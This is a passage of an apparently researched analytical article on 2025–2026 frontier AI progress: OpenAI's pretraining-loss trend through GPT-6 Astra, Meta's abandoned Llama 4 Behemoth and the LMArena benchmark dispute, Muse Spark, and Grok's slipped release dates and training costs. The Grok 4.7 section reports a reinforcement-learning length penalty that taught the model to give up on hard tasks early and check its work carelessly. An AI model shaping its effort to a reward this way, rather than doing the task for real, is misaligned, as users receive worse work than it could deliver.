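Since GPT-4, OpenAI's version number has reached two new whole numbers, 5 and 6. GPT-5's loss was 0.009 lower than that of GPT-4.1 and o3, but 0.017 higher than that of GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra's loss was 0.045 lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest fall between successive entries since GPT-4. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "a new generation of intelligence". Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and the fall in loss supports the claim about pretraining.

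Point releases could lower the loss more than new whole-number versions. The loss fell by 0.060 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more than it fell in the step to GPT-6 Astra and three times as much as it fell from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

OpenAI's naming convention offers a rough way to convert loss into a version number. Adding half a number is supposed to mean ten times the compute, and Mark Chen placed GPT-4.5 one order of magnitude beyond GPT-4. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.037 lower than GPT-4's. If each further drop of 0.037 added half a number, GPT-5 would have been GPT-4.3, GPT-5.5 would have been GPT-4.9, GPT-6 Astra would be GPT-5.8, and GPT-6.2 Astra would be GPT-6.1. On this scale, OpenAI's version numbers were well ahead of its pretraining progress in 2025, and pretraining caught up in the autumn of 2026.

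The conversion is crude because it treats every gain of 0.037 as equally hard. Scaling laws make later gains harder, so it probably understates the progress of recent models. Extrapolated backwards, it labels GPT-3.5 as GPT-3.0. The conversion also ignores post-training, where OpenAI made most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A customer who found GPT-5 far better than GPT-4 was right, but the new version number did not indicate a better base model.

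It is also hard to know in advance what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Pachocki's chart has short labels beside some of the models, such as "fluent conversation" for GPT-3.5, a useful programmer for GPT-5.3-Codex and a cybersecurity expert for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI added these afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. In OpenAI's tests on unsolved mathematics problems, breakthroughs began to come one after another only when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. An outsider could not have predicted this from the smooth fall in loss from 0.83 to 0.78.

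### How sharply the trend changed

METR, the evaluation group that had tested GPT-4.5, fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out the internal model. In this fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

The acceleration is large under every reasonable choice of method, but the factor of seven is less certain. METR gives a range of four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site. Only five values fall in the later period, and the earlier slope depends heavily on its first value. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 the loss fell by 0.009 a year, which would make the later rate about 17 times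 as fast. To track the best base model OpenAI had released so far instead of the latest, one would ignore the smaller models that followed GPT-4.5. The best loss fell from 0.986 in March 2022 to 0.871 in February 2026, or 0.029 a year, which makes the later rate about five times as fast.

The dates are uncertain as a guide to pretraining progress because they are release dates, and a base model can exist for months before OpenAI releases anything built on it. The label beside GPT-6.2 Astra refers to a solved Millennium Prize problem without naming it. On 8 September, OpenAI had announced a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. An internal model considerably stronger than GPT-6 Astra, running as about 10,000 agents, produced the solution. gw guesses that this model was GPT-6.2 Astra or another model with the same pretraining. If so, OpenAI had reached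 a loss of about 0.76 by early September, the month it released GPT-6 Astra with a loss of 0.783. Part of the apparent progress between September and November would then come from the order in which OpenAI released its models.

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. The internal model's loss is 0.032 above the top of that range. At METR's later rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. This only extrapolates the trend, and five data points can't show how long it will last, but the 0.032 gap is smaller than the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

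### Why loss fell faster in 2026

More compute, the simplest explanation for the fall in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, probably accounts for about half of it and certainly not all. Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 47 times its estimate for GPT-4, or 1.7 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.037, as it did for GPT-4.5, the extra compute accounts for a fall of about 0.062. The loss actually fell by 0.130. An error of a factor of three in the compute estimate would change the 0.062 by only 0.018.

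Better methods and data must have supplied the remaining 0.068, which on the same scale is equivalent to a 69-fold increase in compute. That is a little over threefold a year for the three and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, not far above the 2.5-fold improvement that Moonshot reported between two of its models a year apart. Diminishing returns would raise the figure, perhaps by a good deal. Still, the total fall since 2023 is about what steady research and growing clusters might have produced, though an oddly large share of it came in one year.

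gw's explanation addresses the timing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. The date fits GPT-5.5, released in April. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed whatever had been wrong with its large runs, applied two years of ordinary research by people, and then trained several successively larger models on the chips it had accumulated. The five or six months between Spud and the base of GPT-6.2 Astra leave enough room for this, since outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months and runs can overlap. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat", and criticises METR for leaving it out.

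The series fits that account fairly well, but two details are harder to explain. Loss started to fall with GPT-5.3-Codex in February, before Spud, and the biggest drop came in September, whereas a backlog released all at once should have its greatest effect at the start. gw's succession of larger runs would explain the September drop, but that explanation depends as much on compute as on delayed research. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A delay specific to OpenAI would produce that difference, so the comparison gives the account some outside support.

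AI systems may also have sped up the research. This explanation would have the largest consequences, because better models would help build even better ones, and progress could keep accelerating. Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and only part of it to automation, but he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

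A separate OpenAI report of 18 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, supports him with more detail. OpenAI asked its pretraining staff where the important ideas behind each model came from. For GPT-6 Astra, every idea they named came from a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and some said Codex had supplied an important insight. The loss fell by 0.127 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.105 of that drop had already happened by GPT-6 Astra, so AI-generated ideas can't explain most of the acceleration. AI could still have helped throughout by writing code and running experiments, which the question about ideas didn't cover, and people may not remember accurately which insights were theirs.

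The accumulated research and the larger clusters together seem to be the most likely main cause. If so, the backlog of research will run out, and loss should fall more slowly during 2027 unless AI-aided research takes its place. Later releases can test this prediction. The internal model shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

### Whether the measurement could be wrong

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but lists two possible sources of error.

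A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could make progress in 2023 and 2024 look slower than it was. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the switch. A larger vocabulary allows longer tokens, so the same code becomes fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produces 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.913 would be 0.941 on the new scale, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be 0.037 instead of 0.009.

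A new tokenizer could not easily have caused the 2026 fall in loss. To lower the loss from 0.888 to 0.761 on its own, it would have to split the same code into 17% more tokens. OpenAI would have little reason to adopt such a tokenizer, because the extra tokens would make every request more expensive to process. A single switch would also lower the loss only once, but the loss fell with each of five successive entries.

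The other concern is that OpenAI used little test code, as it admits. Differences of a few thousandths, like the 0.002 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, may be chance. A fall of 0.127 is far too large to be chance, especially as OpenAI tested every model on the same code, so an unusually easy passage would be easy for all of them.

Ord also raises a better objection, which is that recent models train with more emphasis on code and so may have improved faster at predicting code than other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested whether this matters. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all with public parameters, and measured the loss of their base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous set. He used only text from after the models' training data ended, to exclude memorised passages. The three sets of results correlated strongly,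 and his main findings were the same whichever he used.

That is reassuring about comparisons across many developers, but Ord is worried about one developer changing its mixture over time. Magic's results show that a developer that strongly favours code can gain much more on some kinds of text than on others. OpenAI has published losses only on its own code, so some of the fall in loss since February 2026 may reflect a shift towards code. OpenAI could show how much by publishing the same series for ordinary prose.

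### Why benchmark scores did not speed up as well

Neither the ECI nor METR's own Capability Index shows a break in trend in 2026. If base models improved several times faster that year, benchmark scores might be expected to rise faster too.

Ivanov's study predicted each model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best models with public parameters. The other 48% was associated with lower loss. If OpenAI's progress had been split the same way before 2026 and loss had then started falling seven times as fast, its ECI would have risen nearly four times as fast as before, but it rose much more slowly than that.

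*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, points out that the ECI of OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI's loss was barely changing at the time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the acceleration across the industry to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his reply to Pachocki on Anthropic's behalf, Kaplan (2026) says that one important property of loss is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's ECI therefore grew fast in 2024 and 2025 while its loss stayed almost flat, and grew at a similar rate in 2026 while its loss fell quickly.

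Techkoll summarises an explanation that three METR researchers proposed on 5 December. They think models differ both in the quality of the base and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Better use of output tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. The balance of these two strengths in OpenAI's models has varied over time. Both indexes let a model write at length, so a model with a weaker base can compensate by reasoning for longer.

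METR calls this a possible explanation and published it as a research note, a format that gets less review than its reports. The explanation works only if gains from longer reasoning happened to slow in 2026 by about as much as gains from pretraining increased. Otherwise, the index's growth rate would have changed. This could have happened if OpenAI moved people and chips from reasoning to pretraining, but the note doesn't show that it did.

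Some of OpenAI's results fit the idea. A study it published on 10 November found that models with lower loss can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. In one test of hacking ability, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.4% of tasks, against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used substantially fewer tokens. On computer tasks it scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. An index that records only a model's best score does not capture these savings in tokens and time.

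### GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

The apparent size of one step depends heavily on the test, as these selected rows from the launch table for GPT-6 Astra show.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 60.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 74.1% | 72.7% |
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 97.6% | 83.0% |
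| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| Scientific command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench Science) | 64.6% | 22.4% |
| Exploiting recent software flaws (ExploitBench, June–August 2026) | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| Unfamiliar interactive environments (ARC-AGI-3) | 99.9% | 7.8% |

The new generation scores 0.3 points higher than the old one on the composite Artificial Analysis index, while the gap between them on ARC-AGI-3 is 92 percentage points. Three Claude models score higher than both on the Artificial Analysis index, the best of them at 65.7, although OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

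The ARC-AGI-3 figures are not strictly comparable. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra with its own software around the model, which changed two settings "to better match real-world performance". OpenAI says the changes do not specifically target the test. The footnote applies only to GPT-6 Astra's score, so the 92 points may reflect both a better model and more favourable settings, in unknown proportions. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called the result a meaningful step change and said the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A large part of the gain therefore probably comes from the model itself.

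There is evidence of a large step even without ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly three times as many of the scientific command-line tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as many of the recent software exploits. OpenAI built the exploit test itself, but it used flaws found in the previous three months, so neither model is likely to have seen the answers in training. GPT-5.6 Sol was already within 5.4 points of a perfect score on GPQA Diamond, so that test could not have shown a large improvement.

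## Llama 4 Behemoth: a model announced before its training ended

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model similar in ambition to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and published benchmark claims for it while it was still training. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-4.5, Meta never released the model. A year later Meta's leading models came from a new laboratory and no longer used the Llama name.

### What Meta announced

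On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed Behemoth. The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025) mentions a report that Meta had delayed the launch several times because the models missed the company's technical targets.

All three models are mixtures of experts, a design Meta had not used for Llama before. The sizes below come from Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), and the token counts from Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

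| Model | Parameters used per token | Total parameters | Experts | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | About 40 trillion |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | About 22 trillion |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 16 | No separate figure |

Meta said its overall data mixture for Llama 4 exceeded 30 trillion tokens. Lockwood gives this as the figure for Behemoth, but the token counts for Scout and Maverick show that a single model could train on much more or much less.

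If Behemoth did train on 30 trillion tokens, C = 6ND gives about 5.2×10^25 FLOP, only 1.4 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta reported using 32,000 GPUs, each running at 390 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the run would take 48 days without interruptions and use 37 million chip-hours, which would cost $74 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Meta presented Behemoth's 390 trillion operations per second per GPU as a sign of high utilisation, but Llama 3.1 405B had reached 400 trillion at 16-bit precision. Behemoth trained at 8-bit precision, which an H100 can process about twice as fast. If the GPUs were H100s, utilisation was about 20%. Behemoth is a mixture of experts, which is harder to run efficiently because the chips must keep sending tokens to one another. DeepSeek-V3, also a mixture of experts, trained at a similar speed.

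### Benchmark claims from an unfinished model

Meta said Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, including MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Meta described it as state of the art among models that do not reason at length before answering. The early version of Behemoth was behind the reasoning models o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

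A developer can test an unfinished model by taking a checkpoint and giving it some post-training. Meta had evidently done some post-training on Behemoth. According to its launch post, the company discarded 95% of the model's fine-tuning examples to keep only the best, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. "Still training" may therefore have meant that pretraining had ended and only post-training was unfinished. Outsiders could not check the scores because they had no access to the model.

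### Behemoth as a teacher

Meta said Behemoth was meant to teach the smaller models through distillation. In ordinary pretraining, a model that reads "I really like" learns only that the next token was "chocolate". In distillation, it also learns the probabilities a larger model gave to "chocolate", "coffee" and every other token, so each example carries more information. Meta trained the smaller models on both the actual next token and the larger model's probabilities, and changed the relative weight of the two during training.

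Computing those probabilities by running Behemoth over Maverick's 22 trillion tokens would take 1.3×10^25 FLOP at two operations per parameter, nearly six times as much as training Maverick itself. Meta avoided most of this computation by codistillation, in which the student learns from predictions that the teacher makes anyway during its own pretraining. Only the extra data that Meta added for the student needed a separate pass through Behemoth.

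Behemoth was useful to Meta as a teacher for Maverick, even though customers never got it. Meta credited distillation from Behemoth with substantial improvements in Maverick's results, but it didn't publish a comparison with a version of Maverick trained without distillation.

### From postponement to abandonment

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth. According to Nusca's summary of the report, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025), engineers had struggled to improve the model's capabilities substantially. Meta had first moved the release to June and now expected it in "fall or later". The company had never publicly committed to a date, so it had missed only its internal targets.

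The New York Times reported in July that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal performance, and that the teams working on it had stopped running new tests once Meta announced a new superintelligence laboratory in June. Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model* reproduces this passage. Two people told the Times that Alexandr Wang, Meta's new chief AI officer, and a few colleagues had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model, according to OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*.

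In reply, a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's policy on open models was "unchanged" and added, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically". Business Ghana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* reprints the statement. This answer left Meta room to drop Behemoth without announcing it.

If the Times's sources were right, Meta completed the training run and cancelled only the release, although Lockwood writes that Meta "aborted" the model. In that case, Meta saved none of the cost of training, but it avoided the cost of serving a model that used 17 times as many parameters per token as Maverick.

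The two reports cover capabilities and internal performance but give no loss figure, so they don't show whether Behemoth missed a scaling forecast. They also don't contradict the launch claims, since a model could beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics and still seem not worth releasing when reasoning models were already ahead of it.

### What may have gone wrong

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) give the most detailed technical explanation in *Meta Superintelligence*, a July article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They believe the problems came from the attention design, a change in how the model assigned tokens to experts, data quality and poorly run experiments. Meta has not confirmed this explanation.

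Attention normally compares each token with every earlier one, which means about 5 billion comparisons for a text of 100,000 tokens. Chunked attention divides the text into blocks and compares tokens only within each block, so ten blocks of 10,000 tokens need a tenth as many comparisons. But the first token of each block can't be compared with anything before it. A sliding window avoids these abrupt boundaries by comparing each token with a fixed number of tokens before it. Some of Behemoth's layers did compare tokens across the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think there were too few of these layers for long chains of reasoning, which run across several blocks. They also say that Meta lacked the tests that would have exposed the problem.

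Suppose a router must assign 1,600 tokens to the 16 experts in a layer, and each token needs one expert. Under token choice, each token goes to the expert that the router rates highest for it, so one expert may receive 400 tokens and another only ten. Under expert choice, each expert receives the 100 tokens that the router rates highest for that expert. All the experts get equal work, which keeps the chips busy, but several experts may receive the same token while other tokens go to none.

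Expert choice also causes a problem when the finished model generates text. During training, an expert can choose from a whole batch of tokens, including later parts of the same text. Those later tokens don't exist yet when the model generates an answer one token at a time, so developers usually finish training such models with token choice. Patel and colleagues say that Meta made this switch partway through Behemoth's run, and that the resulting loss of performance left the model meaningfully worse than one trained with token choice throughout.

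Patel and colleagues also report that Meta switched data sources during the run, from public collections of web pages to its own web crawler. The new source should have been better, but the team had not tested its cleaning process at that scale and struggled to remove bad and duplicate text. They also think Behemoth needed three to four times Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens. That would mean the run took 72 to 96 days and cost $111 million to $148 million, on the same assumptions as before.

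Either change would also have made a forecast from small runs less reliable. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta had put some design choices into the large model without testing them separately, and no one in charge settled the disagreements between competing research groups. Tian Yuandong, a former research director at Meta, gave some support to this last point in November 2025, when he said that limited computing resources had caused internal conflicts as language models became a major focus, according to The Star's *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025). His remarks are evidence of rivalry over chips, but they don't support or contradict the claims about attention and routing. Those claims are specific enough to suggest inside sources, but SemiAnalysis is the only source for them.

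### The LMArena dispute

At launch, Meta also advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for Maverick, which outsiders could check. That put Maverick second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. On LMArena, then often called Chatbot Arena, users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The ratings are calculated from these votes, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of comparisons between them.

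As Meta's launch post stated, the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". Customers could not download that version. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the ranking had impressed him and that he was kicking himself "for not reading the small print". The AI Incident Database reproduces The Verge's article.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version of Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its policy and added the public version of Maverick to the ranking. The experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). By 12 April the public version ranked 32nd.

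Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions and had optimised this one for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also privately tested 27 versions on LMArena in the month before the launch. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competing developer that submits its own models to the ranking. They object that a company can test many versions and publish only the best score. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high.

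However, a 20-point gain adds only three wins in a hundred, so lucky selection probably explains little of the fall from second to 32nd. Tuning a model for the voters' tastes can have a much larger effect. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of LMArena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was critical of Meta, but his account fits LMArena's earlier findings. His accusation differs from the claim that Meta trained on the test questions, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president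 for generative AI, had denied in April 2025.

The dispute concerned Maverick's post-training, so it is not evidence about Behemoth's pretraining. But it is a reason to be cautious about the Behemoth scores, which Meta published in the same post and which also came from a model nobody else could use.

### The new laboratory and Avocado

LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" in Llama 4. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Wang, who had run it. Patel and colleagues put the typical offer to a researcher joining the new laboratory at $200 million over four years. That is more than the cost of renting the computers for Behemoth's training run, even at the higher estimate.

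News organisations reported in December 2025 that Meta was working on a text model code-named Avocado for release in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Meta delays rollout of new AI model code-named 'Avocado'*. On 12 March the New York Times reported that Meta had moved the release from March to at least May. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Avocado's performance fell between that of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. The model lagged behind its leading rivals in reasoning, programming and writing, and Meta's leaders discussed licensing Gemini temporarily, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. As with Behemoth, the sources reported that the model fell short of competitors but did not give its training loss.

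Meta then released a model called Muse Spark on 8 April, more than three weeks before the earliest date in those reports. Muse Spark was probably Avocado. If so, either Meta changed its schedule again or the sources overestimated the delay.

### Muse Spark and the efficiency claim

Muse Spark was the new laboratory's first public model, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a clean break from Llama. Meta kept the model proprietary, though Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open models. Meta also disclosed less than it had about Llama 4. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama*, it withheld the parameter count, architecture and training data. The same article reports that Muse Spark came fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. But Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future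 of Meta Superintelligence*, found that it trailed two open Chinese models of about the same date, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks.

Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the new recipe can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta estimated this reduction from a scaling law fitted to a series of small models.

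The claim therefore compares two recipes at equal performance. It doesn't mean that Muse Spark's own run used a tenth of Maverick's compute. Meta attributes the pretraining gain to changes in architecture, optimisation and data. VentureBeat mistakenly attributed it to "thought compression", a separate effect in which reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason in fewer tokens.

Maverick's 22 trillion tokens imply about 2.2×10^24 FLOP. A tenth of that is about half the compute Meta used for OPT-175B in 2021. Meta's tenfold comparison with Maverick is ambiguous, however, because Maverick was distilled from Behemoth. If Meta counted only Maverick's own compute, the new recipe matched a model that also benefited from Behemoth's compute, and the true gain is larger than tenfold.

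Part of the tenfold gain reflects how inefficient Llama 4 was. Magic puts Muse Spark's recipe at 3.3 times the efficiency of Kimi K2's. Dividing ten by 3.3 suggests that Kimi K2's recipe was already about three times as efficient as Maverick's, though both models came out in the same year. The two ratios may come from different tests, so this estimate is rough, but it is the best public evidence that Llama 4's weakness began in pretraining.

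### A new name for a larger base model

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta described Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which the company uses each generation to validate its methods before training a larger one. Patel and colleagues thought Llama 4 had lacked this kind of preparation. Meta kept the name for an update in July, Muse Spark 1.1. It took the next step on 12 October 2026 with Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it built on larger base models than Muse Spark 1.3.

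Meta trained the Wonder models at Prometheus, its new computing complex in Ohio, which Kan and colleagues describe as 27 data centres on six campuses. One campus is at least 75 kilometres from the others. The delay in sending data that far makes it hard to synchronize all the chips, so pretraining can run in one region while reinforcement learning runs across several.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) includes an experiment on a problem familiar from Llama 4, in which models score well on popular benchmarks but do worse on other tasks. Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted each model's scores on tasks targeted in post-training against its scores on untargeted tasks. When the two models scored the same on targeted tasks, Wonder Full scored higher on untargeted ones. Meta attributes the difference to Wonder Full's larger base model, which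 is plausible, but it also changed the post-training. Giving both base models identical post-training would separate the two effects.

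## Grok: release dates promised in public and what was delivered

Elon Musk regularly announces release dates for the Grok models, and anyone can compare them with the actual releases. Meta, by contrast, never gave a public release date for Behemoth, so outsiders learned of its delay only from leaks. Musk founded xAI, the company behind Grok, in 2023. His rocket company SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and it now operates as SpaceXAI.

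### Promised and actual dates

The table counts each slip from the last day of the promised period. For models still unreleased, it counts up to 7 December 2026.

| Model | Promise made | Promised release | Actual release | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | By September 2024 | By December 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 7 weeks |
| Grok 4 | 27 June 2025 | Just after 4 July 2025 | 9 July 2025 | Under a week |
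| Grok 5 | During 2025 | End of 2025 | None | 49 weeks so far |
| Grok 5 | Late 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | None | 36 weeks so far |
| Grok 5 | August 2026 | End of 2026 | None | Not yet due |
| Grok 5 | 10 November 2026 | January or February 2027 | None | Not yet due |
| Grok 4.5 | 25 May 2026 | By 15 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 3 weeks |
| Grok 4.7 | Before 12 September 2026 | 12 September 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 1 week |
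| Grok 4.8 | 28 June 2026 | October 2026 (implied) | Limited testing only | 5 weeks so far |

Musk's promise for Grok 3 was fairly loose, as Fortune (2024) quoted him as "hoping to release Grok-3 by December". Grok 4 appears to have been on time mainly because Musk gave the date less than two weeks ahead. In late April 2025 he had promised Grok 3.5 for the following week, but xAI never released a model with that name. If Grok 4 replaced it, customers waited about two months longer than he had told them.

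Grok 5 has been delayed the most. Its original date was the end of 2025, according to R&D World, a trade publication. Musk then postponed it to early 2026, according to a MarketWatch report relayed by WeShop AI. By August the target was the end of 2026, after two smaller updates, according to CometAPI. On 10 November Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He thought Grok 5 should beat Opus 5.5, perhaps after another two or three months, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article. In late 2025 he had expected Grok 5 within about four months, so the expected wait was only a month or two shorter a year later.

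The October date for Grok 4.8 is inferred from Musk's promise in June to release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, which IANS reported in *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Grok 4.5 followed in July (Axios, *Scoop*, 8 July 2026), Grok 4.6 in August (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 12 August 2026) and Grok 4.7 in September. Grok 4.8 was next, but several versions of it were still in beta testing in early December.

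### Delays after pretraining

A late release doesn't mean that pretraining was late. Musk's statements about the 2026 models mostly point to trouble in post-training.

Musk posted on 25 May that V9-Medium, a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished training and was two to three weeks from release, according to Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026). On 9 June, Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) still gave mid-June as the target. The model came out 44 days after Musk's post, under the name Grok 4.5. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had taken at least twice as long as he expected.

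Grok 4.7 was late, probably because of a fault in its reinforcement learning, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). Developers often deduct points for long responses, since every extra token costs money. The deduction for Grok 4.7 was apparently so large that the model gave up on hard tasks too early and checked its work carelessly. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point, a long attempt loses 0.4 points, and the model solves a certain kind of task three times in ten, then trying earns −0.1 points on average. Giving up at once earns zero, so training teaches the model to give up.

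SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) says that the finished model works longer on difficult tasks and checks its work more carefully. It scored 38.0% on a test of long command-line tasks, up from 20.3% for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7 had both a new, larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run, so the score doesn't show how much the larger base contributed.

On 14 September Musk said Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, would finish training that week and start reinforcement learning. On 10 November he said it had entered reinforcement learning, about seven weeks behind that schedule. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that Musk attributed the delay to his engineers replacing two widely used open-source tools with their own C and C++ software for reinforcement learning and inference, and extensively revising the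 fine-tuning data. The whole software rewrite, which also covered pretraining, took six to eight months. Musk said Grok 4.8 differed greatly from its predecessor and its scores were rising, but it had not yet impressed him.

### What Grok 4 took to train

Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 starts from what is known about Grok 3 and assumes how far xAI scaled up from there. At the speed of the invented run, those hours yield about 3.5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI converts the hours into electricity as follows:

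246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 315 million kWh

The 0.7 kW is the maximum power of one H100. The factor of 2.03 accounts for other hardware, such as network switches, and the factor of 1.2 for cooling and losses in the electrical transformers. The last factor reflects that chips in training draw about three-quarters of their peak power on average. Epoch AI rounds the result to 310 gigawatt-hours and compares it with the energy that a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

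Epoch's estimate of $490 million at rental prices assumes $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, which gives a range of $467 million to $541 million. At Epoch's assumed price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity cost $25 million to $62 million, at most about an eighth of the total.

These ranges leave out the uncertainty in the chip-hours. If xAI used half as many, the cost and the electricity would both halve. Estimates of the carbon emissions differ by about a factor of two. Epoch calculates 154,000 tonnes, whereas Stanford's figure is 72,816 tonnes, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate*.

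### Colossus and what SpaceX spent

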